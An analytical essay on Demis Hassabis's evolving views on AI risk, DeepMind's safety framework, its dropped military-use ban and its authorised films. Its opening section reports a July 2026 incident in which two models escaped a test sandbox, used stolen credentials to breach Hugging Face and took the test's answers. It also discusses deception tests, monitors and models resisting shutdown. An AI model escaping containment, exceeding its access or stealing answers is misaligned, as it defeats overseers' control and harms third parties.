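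This works only if the test can catch a good liar. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive, that the test catches 80% of the deceptive ones, and that honest models always pass. The chance that a model which passes is nonetheless deceptive is then

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If the test catches only 20% of deceptive models because many recognise it and behave well, the chance rises to about 8%, slightly below the 10% before the test. Hassabis told Patel that existing tests weren't good enough at detecting deception or whether a model can copy its own code to another computer.

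He also wanted "hardened sandboxes", closed computer environments secure enough to keep the AI in and hackers out. Researchers could then let a model misbehave without consequences. An incident in July 2026 showed how hard these sandboxes are to build. According to Nolan, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. Once on the internet, they used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that it came from OpenAI's own tests. Sandboxes therefore have to be designed for models that can find new vulnerabilities.

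Hassabis also suggested using narrow AI tools to check general ones. Patel had asked how anyone would supervise a system that submits a million lines of code at once, far more than a person can review. Hassabis proposed specialised programs that would analyse and summarise what the system was doing. A program that can only look for security flaws is easier to trust because it has no goals of its own to hide. But it may miss problems outside its speciality, and a checker with a broader understanding would need checking too.

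The last measure is to analyse a model's internal representations, an approach Hassabis likes to call "virtual brain analytics". Neuroscientists record brain activity while a person does a task, and AI researchers can do the same with a neural network, with the advantage that they can measure every artificial neuron. They look for a pattern of activity that appears whenever the model deals with some concept, such as a false statement. Then they strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they expect. If this worked well, it could reveal a lie that wasn't apparent from the model's answers. Hassabis said the techniques weren't yet sophisticated enough to show, for example, which part of a network was improving at both language and code. He had been encouraging his friends in computational neuroscience to work on the problem.

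He also acknowledged to Patel that the mathematical proofs he had hoped for in 2022 would be hard to produce for systems like these, and said he would want "at least empirical bounds", a small retreat from his earlier position. He added that he would need to understand the systems much better before he could say what tests a model would have to pass for him to feel comfortable continuing.

### The safety framework and Gemini 2.5 Pro

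Patel also asked whether DeepMind would publish a framework like those of the other two major labs, which say they won't continue without certain safeguards if a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Hassabis said it would. He said DeepMind already applied such rules internally, through safety councils that Shane Legg and others chaired, and would publish papers and blog posts about them "throughout the course of the year".

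He kept this promise. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, less than three months later. It works roughly like this:

1. Researchers define "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. One example is a model that gives a non-expert significant help in developing a biological weapon.
2. They test models regularly and set a warning threshold below each level, so that they have time to prepare. The original version aimed for a round of tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, and after every three months of progress in refining a model.
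3. If a model crosses a warning threshold, Google plans its response, which can include tighter security for the weights and stricter limits on what users can do.

Google revised the framework twice in 2025. In February it recommended a security level for each capability and added a method for handling deceptive models, in which an automated monitor reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor is close to the narrow checking tool that Hassabis had described to Patel. In September Google added harmful manipulation and paid more attention to models that might resist correction or shutdown. It also extended safety reviews to some models that it uses only internally. Hassabis's later plan for a standards body largely leaves out the danger from such models.

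The framework is weaker than the commitment to stop that Patel had asked for. The February version says that Google may respond to a dangerous model by pausing its release or further development, but that Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This condition is understandable, since a safeguard at one company does little good if its competitors release equally dangerous models without it. But it allows a race between developers to lower safety standards, because Google's policy then depends on what its competitors do.

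Days after it published the framework, Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with other AI companies at a summit in Seoul. The companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before release, and to be open about how they did so and about any role outsiders played.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without a model card, which is a developer's description of a model and how it was tested. Google published a short card about three weeks later and more detailed safety results after that. The detailed results showed that the model had reached none of the critical levels but had crossed the warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

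In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Dear Sir Demis*, an open letter to Hassabis supported by 60 British parliamentarians. The letter expresses "profound concern" about a failure to honour the Seoul commitments. Baroness Chakrabarti, who supported the letter, said that "AI safety commitments without transparency are meaningless". Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

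The commitments set no deadline for publishing results, so it is hard to show that Google broke their literal terms. Although developers normally improve an experimental model before documenting it fully, members of the public were using this one, and the experimental label made it no safer for them. A safety report published weeks after the release can't help anyone outside the company decide whether the release was wise.

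The outside review that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 is much stricter, since it would start 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the review would have started on 23 February 2025, more than seven weeks before Google published even the short card. Hassabis was still in charge of Gemini when he wrote the proposal, and he didn't need a new law to have his own models reviewed this way.

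### Belief, timescale or tone

Hassabis's warnings became more urgent in 2026. In May he told Axios that Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, was "a good warning shot across the bow" and that safety work "needs to be accelerated". In June he told Semafor that "bio, nuclear, other kinds of risks" would follow, "maybe in the next couple of years". *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in his July essay he described a "precious window" before AGI arrived.

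His shorter forecast for AGI could explain most of this. For example, someone might always have thought that AGI, once built, has a 5% chance of escaping control with disastrous results. If he thinks there is a 5% chance of AGI in the next ten years, the risk over that decade is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If he later raises the chance of AGI to 90%, the risk rises to 4.5%, which is 18 times higher, although he hasn't changed his mind about how dangerous AGI is. These numbers are invented, since Hassabis gives none for the danger. In 2015 he put AGI many decades away, so he could consistently believe that it was dangerous and that the newspapers were scaring people about it too early.

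Hassabis's 2015 remark, "Of course we can stop it", is about whether people can control AI, whenever it arrives, so timescale doesn't explain it. In July 2025 he listed "how controllable are they going to be" among the things that nobody knew. If he meant the 2015 remark literally, he had changed his mind. But he may have been more worried in 2015 than he sounded. He told Patel that he and Legg had been thinking about the dangers since before they founded DeepMind, and Legg was already describing a nightmare scenario in public in 2009.

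His tone is the hardest to interpret because he adjusts it on purpose. In May 2026 he said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being a point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. He later admitted to Axios that such phrases were "a little bit provocative" and that he chose them partly to make governments and economists prepare. If he chooses alarming words to prompt action, he could also have chosen soothing ones in 2015, when alarm might have led to restrictions on a young company that Google had just bought. His choice of words is therefore weak evidence of how worried he was in either year.

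Hassabis's requests are better evidence of how he sees the risks than his descriptions of his outlook, because he has to defend the requests to the people they would burden. In 2015 he signed a request for research. In 2023 he suggested an international body to audit AI. In 2025 he said that the risks probably needed ten times more work, and in 2026 he proposed compulsory tests and a way to coordinate a slowdown. Yet he used the phrase "cautious optimism" with Fridman in 2025, and it still described his position in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*. His optimism seems to have lasted, even as the measures he asks for have become much more demanding.

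The most likely explanation is that the timescale changed most, his confidence that people could control AI fell somewhat, and he then chose to speak more forcefully about the risks. A private written estimate of the danger from about 2015 would help distinguish a change in his beliefs from a change in his tone. Even a rough p(doom) today would also help if he gave another a few years later.

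## The ban on military use and the promise of outside oversight

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly accepted two conditions: nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and Google would set up an ethics board to oversee the work. By the end of 2025, the US military was using models built by Google DeepMind, and a committee made up mostly of Google executives had taken over reviewing DeepMind's research.

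### The two conditions

Neither company has published the sale contract, so outsiders know about its terms only from press reports and from Hassabis. In 2015 he said "we've ruled out" military uses. That July he signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, so the sale's ban on military use was consistent with his other public positions.

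Read literally, the condition was broader than a ban on weapons because it also covered harmless military work such as scheduling lorry repairs. But it applied only to DeepMind's technology, so Google could still sell the armed forces anything its other researchers had made. Google gave up very little by making the promise while DeepMind was a separate laboratory with hardly any products.

Hassabis was vaguer about the ethics board. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* repeats a remark he made to MIT Technology Review in 2014, that DeepMind was "still playing Atari games" but "on the first rungs of the ladder". The Guardian's February 2016 profile reported that the board met in private. Such a board can reasonably discuss unreleased research in private, but keeping its members' names secret is harder to justify, because nobody outside could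 judge how independent they were.

### A board with power over AGI

Hodson gave the fullest account of the board's powers in 2019. According to a person familiar with the agreement, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, under the control of the Ethics Board, and it stopped Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. A second source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

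If this account is right, the board protected DeepMind's founders by placing a serious legal constraint on Google. But it was a weak form of outside oversight and did much less to protect the public from the founders, who would have been judging their own work.

The agreement also depended on the definition of AGI. Hassabis's definition is so demanding that, by his reckoning, nobody had built AGI by October 2026. Under a literal reading of the agreement, the board's strongest power would never have applied to AlphaFold, Gemini or anything else DeepMind has made.

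Little is known about what the board did. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a meeting of a Google safety council at Musk's company SpaceX, which Hassabis and Larry Page attended, among others. Musk, a member, left thinking the council was worthless, according to an aide, and it apparently never met again. He helped to found OpenAI in the same year as the meeting. His case shows that outside oversight of AGI is difficult in practice because some of the people best placed to provide it want to build AGI themselves.

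Hassabis may not have been the board's main advocate. A *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on the website LessWrong says Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for one. Suleyman moved from DeepMind to Google in 2019, before the negotiations over DeepMind's independence ended.

Suleyman tried outside oversight himself, with mixed results. When he set up DeepMind Health in 2016 to build Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient was deteriorating, he also created an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British health care and technology. Unlike the ethics board's members, the panel's were publicly named and free to speak. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson he left because he thought the panel was more for show than for real scrutiny. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and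 Suleyman had reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought its freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged.

In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that Google couldn't use the data for other products, so whether the company broke the promise is debatable. But the panel had no power to stop the merger, and Google had shown that it could reorganise DeepMind whenever it had a good enough reason.

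### The end of the independence talks

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for a structure that would have made such a reorganisation harder. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the options they proposed, including a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups. The Journal's reporter, Parmy Olson, wrote that the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. In her 2024 book *Supremacy*, she writes that they called the planned organisation a "global interest company".

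The founders were in a weak position to insist. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff alone, and Alphabet was its only shareholder. It needed either Google's money or another backer willing to lose a similar amount every year. The founders did have some leverage. Besides the Review Agreement, Hodson mentions the good publicity DeepMind generated and its researchers' loyalty to Hassabis, which mattered because Google didn't want to lose them to Facebook or Apple.

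Google called off the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article in The Verge, identifies this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Members of an internal committee can see confidential plans and cancel projects, but they answer to the company that profits from those projects. The founders had wanted to avoid this conflict of interest. The fate of the original Review Agreement isn't publicly known.

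After ChatGPT came out, Hassabis had less reason to want distance from Google, because he needed Google's computers to compete. In spring 2023, around the time DeepMind merged with Google Brain, he told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

Hassabis hasn't given up on the idea of outside oversight, since the standards body he proposed in July 2026 would have a majority-independent board. Unlike the 2014 board, which would have constrained only Google, it would cover every leading developer and so wouldn't put Google at a disadvantage.

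### The pledges of 2018

Google set its first public limits on military AI in response to staff protests. The company had developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and some resigned. Google didn't renew the contract.

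On 7 June 2018 Google published seven AI principles, followed by a list of applications that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research". It also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", so it never said the list was permanent.

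The principles were looser than DeepMind's condition because they allowed many kinds of military work. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. But the principles applied to the whole company, so they covered far more technology than DeepMind's condition did.

A month later Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human approving the attack. DeepMind also signed as an organisation. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Hassabis had made the promise personally, so Google couldn't withdraw it for him by changing its policies. The pledge was much narrower than the 2014 condition, because it didn't cover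 weapons that need human approval to attack, such as a drone that finds a target and waits for an officer to press a button.

### Defence work through Google Cloud

Google could keep its ban on weapons and still have military customers because it sold them general computing services. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google and three competitors to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. A cloud company rents out computers, storage and ready-made AI tools. It usually doesn't design the customer's application and may not know exactly what the application does.

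After the 2023 merger, this business conflicted directly with DeepMind's promise. DeepMind's main product was now Gemini, which Google Cloud was offering to customers. To keep the 2014 condition, Google would have had to withhold its best AI models from every armed force and intelligence agency while selling them everything else.

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, asked the company to end its military contracts in a letter dated May 2024. TIME reported that August that they wanted DeepMind to investigate whether militaries were using its technology, cut off any that were, and create a new body to prevent military use in future. In effect, they wanted both of the 2014 conditions again. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told staff that the company would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's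 terms of service. Google said that Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive military work relating to weapons or intelligence.

Ibrahim's answer was consistent with Google's 2018 principles but didn't meet the 2014 condition, which had ruled out all military use. The standard had changed by then, although Google's list of forbidden applications was still in place.

### February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed that list. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reports that the whole passage was gone, based on a comparison of the page with earlier screenshots. Hassabis and James Manyika announced the new principles in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They didn't use the word "weapons" in it or tell readers that Google had dropped a list of forbidden applications.

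They gave three reasons for the update. AI had become a general-purpose technology, as widespread as mobile phones. Governments and international bodies had published their own standards, which companies could now follow. And there was a global competition for AI leadership "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They said "democracies should lead" and work with companies to build AI that "supports national security".

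Some of the old content survived. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" (The Star, *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025) and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It still promises to check that benefits "substantially outweigh" risks, a phrase it used in 2018. The main change is that Google now judges each weapon or surveillance project on its merits, where before it would have refused. The table applies each commitment, read literally, to four possible uses of a Google DeepMind model.

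| Use | 2014 condition | 2018 autonomous weapons pledge | Google's principles, 2018 | Google's principles since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting army paperwork | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Analysing drone footage for intelligence | Forbidden | Allowed, unless it supports an autonomous weapon | Depends on the purpose | Case by case |
| A weapon that fires only when an officer approves | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Case by case |
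| A weapon that chooses and kills by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Case by case, with "appropriate human oversight" |

Hassabis gave the geopolitical reason again in a TIME interview that spring. He said the world had become more dangerous and that people could no longer take the success of democratic values for granted.

This is a serious argument. In 2014 DeepMind's programs played Atari games, and letting an army use them would have made no difference to any country's security. By 2025 Russia had been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine for three years, and Chinese laboratories were building models nearly as good as American ones. If the best AI companies in democracies refuse all military work and those in authoritarian states don't, democracies could end up weaker without war becoming any less automated. A total ban would also rule out some uses most people would welcome,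 such as protecting hospitals from a hostile state's hackers.

The argument supports defence work for democratic governments, but the 2018 principles already allowed much of that. It is a reasonable case for dropping the ban on weapons but a poor one for dropping the ban on surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms, because a commitment to freedom and human rights is a reason to keep that ban. Google also did not limit its new policy to democracies or to defensive uses, though it could have.

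It is also in tension with Hassabis's later comments. A few months afterwards, he told Fridman that "winning" was the wrong way to think about AGI and that he wanted countries to build it together. Rival governments are less likely to join a shared laboratory run by people who supply the other side's military, though someone can want international cooperation and still prepare for it to fail.

In The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, said that removing the harm clause erased the work of the many people who had campaigned for it, and that Google would now probably deploy technology that can kill people. The privacy group EPIC called the replacement vague in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). That criticism seems right, because employees could cite the old list against a particular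 contract, but almost any contract can pass a test in which the company itself judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a trade union, partly because of the change.

Competition was probably another reason. By the end of 2024 Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all opened their models to American defence work. But OpenAI and Anthropic still prohibited customers from using their models to develop weapons, so Google could have competed for some of this work without dropping its own ban. The immediate revenue was also small for Google. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than 0.06% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Google had more to gain from good relations with a government that buys a great deal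 of cloud computing and can regulate AI.

### The Pentagon's classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its roughly three million staff to use for unclassified work. This was military use of DeepMind's technology, even if most of it was paperwork.

In April 2026, Google made a much more contentious agreement to provide AI for classified work. On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

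Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had tried to prevent the deal. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes how the Pentagon tried to intimidate Anthropic, which was refusing to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Jeff Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers insisted to staff that Google wouldn't give in. Turner drafted a set of red lines and oversight rules for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. He says that Google never evaluated it. (Dean left in August to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).)

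Turner reports that after Google signed, Hassabis insisted that its AI principles "haven't changed". That is true if he meant since February 2025, but not if he meant since 2018, because he and Manyika had written in a blog post that "we're updating our own AI Principles". Staff who had joined while the old list was in force had good reason to find the remark evasive.

Turner also answers the geopolitical argument. He thinks Google could "work with Western democracies" and try to "beat China" without accepting every demand that President Trump makes. A company can sell to the Pentagon and still write enforceable limits into the contract. The counter-argument is that a customer with eight suppliers can drop the most demanding one, which gives each supplier a reason to ask for weaker limits than it wants.

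He also contests the argument that the Pentagon has "only API access", meaning that it can send requests to a model and receive answers but doesn't get the model's weights. This makes it harder for anyone to copy the model or remove its safeguards, but Google still doesn't learn what the answers are for. On a classified network, people without security clearance can't see the requests, so even the independent board that DeepMind's founders once wanted would have needed the Pentagon's agreement to check how soldiers used the model.

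Resignations continued for months. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) covers a Google director who left in June over the contracts and called the decision "unavoidable". Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had begun to doubt the company when she learned about Nimbus. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the classified contract. She told Biddle that the technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

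Her objection goes further than Turner's. He wanted enforceable limits, but she told colleagues that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would do more good than harm, and that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society was "a terrible idea". EconoTimes cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to. Hodson had listed the researchers' loyalty in 2019 as one of Hassabis's sources of power over Google, but by 2026 some of them were leaving because of an agreement Google had made while he was running DeepMind.

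### What remains of the words of 2015

Hassabis's 2015 statement that "we've ruled out" military use has been untrue since December 2025 at the latest. Nobody who heard him then would have thought the condition covered only the technology of the company Google bought in 2014 and not Gemini, which a merged division built, though a lawyer might read it that way. It is less clear whether the exclusion of intelligence use has also ended. The Pentagon's classified networks make such use likely, because the Pentagon runs several intelligence agencies, but there is no public account of which agencies use Gemini or for what.

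Hassabis may still be keeping the autonomous weapons pledge. There is no public evidence that Google DeepMind has helped build a weapon that kills without human approval, and he hasn't withdrawn his signature. But the pledge covers "use" as well as development, and he can no longer be sure he is keeping it when the customer's work is secret.

Changing his mind about military work was defensible, and he gave his reasons in public. He was less open about the promise, because the 2025 post doesn't mention the conditions of the sale or explain when they stopped applying. Google's commercial stake explains more here than it does for his forecasts or his views on risk. The ban was easy to keep while DeepMind made game-playing programs, but it became expensive once Google was selling DeepMind's models to everyone. By then, the board that might have defended the ban had lost its independence.

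## The authorised films and the company podcast as records

More people have probably learned about Hassabis from a film than from any of his interviews. The director Greg Kohs has made two documentaries about DeepMind, *AlphaGo* (2017) and *The Thinking Game* (2024), both with the company's cooperation. The mathematician Hannah Fry has also interviewed Hassabis several times on DeepMind's own podcast since 2019. In the films especially, he seems to have pursued one aim since childhood, so it matters who chose the material and what they left out.

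### How the films came about

According to an interview with the filmmakers in Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, *AlphaGo* began when Hassabis asked whether Google Creative Lab could send a camera crew to Seoul for AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Gary Krieg, who produced both films, was then working at the lab, an in-house creative team at Google. He and his colleagues chose Kohs, who had worked for the lab before and was "a trusted filmmaker". The crew first went to London to film the team finishing the program, and by the second day in Seoul they had decided to make a feature film.

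It is less clear who paid for the films. Neither film credits Google or DeepMind as a production company. The Tribeca Film Festival's listing for *The Thinking Game* names Krieg as producer and Tom Dore and Jonathan Fildes as executive producers, but names no funder. The blog post *The thinking game and DeepMind story* (2026) describes the second film as "co-produced by the company itself", which the credits don't confirm. Kohs and Krieg didn't tell Ain't It Cool News who paid or who approved the final cut.

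Who controls the final cut matters more than who funds the film, because a director can keep control while taking a company's money, or give it up in return for access even when the money comes from elsewhere. Trading control for access is common in music documentaries. A director who made a film about the rapper Lil Wayne told the International Documentary Association that hardly any musicians now let a crew in "without having full control over the material". This doesn't show that DeepMind had such an arrangement, but a laboratory with unpublished research to protect would have had good reasons to want one.

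The makers are more open about their access. Kohs said they could go anywhere in the laboratory, provided they didn't tell one team what another was doing. Krieg recalled that Hassabis advised them early on to "focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it", which appealed to them as storytellers. In a statement printed in Elon University's *‘The Thinking Game’ award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17*, Kohs said that much of the jargon went over his head, so he filmed furrowed brows and distant gazes. He removed much of the science after test audiences couldn't follow the early cuts. The films are therefore better evidence of how DeepMind's researchers felt than of what they did.

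*AlphaGo* opened in New York in September 2017 and went to Netflix. The whole film was online by March 2020, according to The Loop's *AlphaGo full documentary movie* (2020). *The Thinking Game* premiered at Tribeca on 7 June 2024, went on sale online in February 2025 and reached British cinemas that March. Google then released it free on DeepMind's YouTube channel on 25 November 2025 to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. An encyclopaedia article, *The Thinking Game*, gives 200 million views in four weeks. A YouTube view can be far shorter than the film's 83 minutes, so probably far fewer people watched it to the end. There is no comparable figure for *AlphaGo* on Netflix.

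### What is in *The Thinking Game*

Two machine-made summaries cover the film. Deciphr AI's *The Thinking Game* quotes lines from it, and Video Highlight's *The Thinking Game* summarises it in order. Both often fail to identify the speaker, and one calls Hassabis "Deus", so their wording is only approximate.

Kohs started filming DeepMind in 2016. Anything earlier in the film must be somebody's recollection or older footage.

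| What the film covers | When it happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Theme Park and Cambridge | 1980s and 1990s | Recollection |
| Founding DeepMind and learning Atari games | 2010 to 2013 | Mostly recollection |
| The sale to Google | 2014 | Recollection |
| The match against Lee Sedol | 2016 | Filmed at the time |
| AI agents playing StarCraft | 2018 to 2019 | Filmed at the time |
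| AlphaFold's two competitions | 2018 and 2020 | Filmed at the time |
| The decision to release AlphaFold's predictions | 2021 | Filmed at the time |

Neither summary contains a date for AGI. Video Highlight mentions someone, presumably Hassabis, hoping to achieve it within his lifetime, in a passage next to one about the 2018 protein competition. Hassabis was born in 1976, so AGI in 2050 or later could still fall within his lifetime. The hope therefore fits his 2016 estimate of "decades away" better than a 20-year project due to finish in 2030. A machine's paraphrase of a hope is weak evidence, but there is little else from those years. Deciphr AI quotes the question of how many big breakthroughs AGI still requires but omits the answer, which would be useful because Hassabis rarely put a number on this before 2022.

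The film has more about risk than its publicity suggests. One speaker is "very worried" about some military uses of AI, and another says that moving fast and breaking things is "exactly what we should not be doing". The film also draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders, in this telling, were too excited to think about the ethics until it was late. Another speaker says that AGI is coming "whether we do it here at Deep Mind or not". The speaker gives this as a reason to build institutions to protect people, but it is also a convenient reason for DeepMind to carry on.

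The film raises the worry that Google, as a commercial owner, might interfere with DeepMind's researchers, and responds by citing the computing power and independence that DeepMind received. It is franker about AlphaFold. The team beat its nearest competitor by almost 50% in 2018, but its predictions were still too poor for biologists to use. Deciphr AI quotes one team member as saying "We knew we sucked" and adding that the whole field was still bad at the problem.

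### What Kohs left out

Neither summary mentions ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepMind's merger with Google Brain. A machine-generated summary can miss a passing reference, but is unlikely to miss a whole scene. Kohs had time to cover these developments, because the film refers to a global AI safety summit, the first of which was held in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. The film includes conversations with an AI assistant and the line "It really feels like we're in a race to AGI", but apparently doesn't tell viewers that Google had reorganised DeepMind to compete in that race.

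The independence talks are also missing from the summaries, although they ended in April 2021, around the time Kohs was filming. His access to every room in the laboratory may not have included the negotiations with Alphabet.

The film may also leave out Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, and Elixir, the games studio that Hassabis ran for seven years and closed. By the premiere, Suleyman was running a competing AI business at Microsoft. Ain't It Cool News, whose reporter had just watched the film, names DeepMind's founders as Hassabis, Legg and Peter Thiel, and says Hassabis turned to AGI after university, omitting Elixir. These mistakes may reflect the film, since neither summary mentions Suleyman or Elixir, and Video Highlight says a "duo" decided to start DeepMind.

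Kohs leaves out Elixir, whose ambitious game disappointed people and whose closure doesn't fit a story in which each stage of Hassabis's life prepared him for the next. He does show other failures, AlphaFold's poor first predictions and early defeats at StarCraft, but these come just before successes and make them more impressive.

The film covers military use, but that part is now out of date. According to Video Highlight, viewers hear that Google promised, when it bought DeepMind, to keep the technology out of "military surveillance". Nearly 200 employees had written a letter about military contracts the month before the premiere. By the time Google put the film on YouTube, it had removed the ban on weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles, and within weeks of the upload the Pentagon was offering Gemini to its staff. Google did make the promise, but people watching in late 2025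 could easily have thought it still applied. Google could have corrected this in the video's description, which it did update to mention the Nobel Prize awarded for AlphaFold four months after the premiere.

### The company's own podcast

Google DeepMind's *The Podcast* is credited as "Commissioned by Google DeepMind", and the company can choose the guests and cut the recordings. Fry is the presenter, not an outside journalist with her own editor.

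The company's publicity is more one-sided than the interviews. Google DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* describes the conversation that closed the 2022 series. It advertises his reasons for believing in AGI, his optimism about the world's problems and a story about meeting Stephen Hawking, but it doesn't mention his suggestion that developers might pause near AGI to examine their systems. That suggestion is now the most important thing he said in the conversation. Without the episode, it would be much harder to show that, before ChatGPT's release, he was already talking about a pause.

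An episode from August 2024 is useful for the same reason. Hassabis told Fry that regulation had to be nimble because the technology was changing quickly. He would start by strengthening existing rules in areas such as health and transport, test the most advanced systems, and regulate around the results perhaps a couple of years later. His essay proposing compulsory tests appeared in July 2026, almost two years after the episode. Setbacks and Google's interests may have influenced the timing, but he had described the sequence in advance.

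He also told Fry in that episode that DeepMind had been a 20-year project and that he wouldn't be surprised to see AGI within the next decade. He had said the same to Patel six months earlier, in nearly the same words, so speaking on a podcast paid for by Google did not change his answer on this subject. The later statement adds little evidence about the original plan because it repeats the earlier one.

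Racing is a better subject for comparison. In December 2025 Fry read Hassabis his recent remark that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and perhaps cured cancer, and asked whether something had been lost. According to Versolexis, he answered that "we lost and gained something". He said commercial success had created a "pretty crazy race condition", with companies and even countries rushing to overtake one another, which made rigorous science harder. But commercial success had also brought in more resources and let the public try systems only a few months behind the best. He said Google was trying to do both science and products, and "I think we're getting that balance right."

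A month later, at Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed, and he said he thought so. In the Stanford conversation that spring, which McDowell published, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and asked for "smart regulation".

Hassabis's three answers don't contradict each other, but their emphasis differs. He described the race to Fry mainly as an obstacle to good science that Google was handling well, and outside the company as a danger that might require everyone to slow down. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since Fry asked what had been lost because of the race and Chang asked whether he would stop. Unlike most friendly hosts, Fry had also quoted Hassabis's own words back to him.

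### How a selected record makes him look steadier

Kohs has said that many lines of research were under way when he started filming. Suppose a laboratory has ten ambitious projects, each with a 20% chance of a major success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A crew that filmed all ten and kept only the best story would nearly always have a film about a vision that came true. Viewers would see only the one success, and might well conclude that its leaders had foreseen it.

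Kohs says he recognised AlphaFold's promise early. Within the first year of filming that team, about six years before the Nobel Prize, the crew pinned up a card with a drawing of a medal and the code name "ABBA". When Hassabis asked about it, they told him only the code name. Krieg, however, says that on the first day nobody expected a prize, because the problem seemed insurmountable. Both men were speaking after the prize. They had chosen AlphaFold as their subject before it, but the editing continued after the 2020 competition, by which time the film had its ending.

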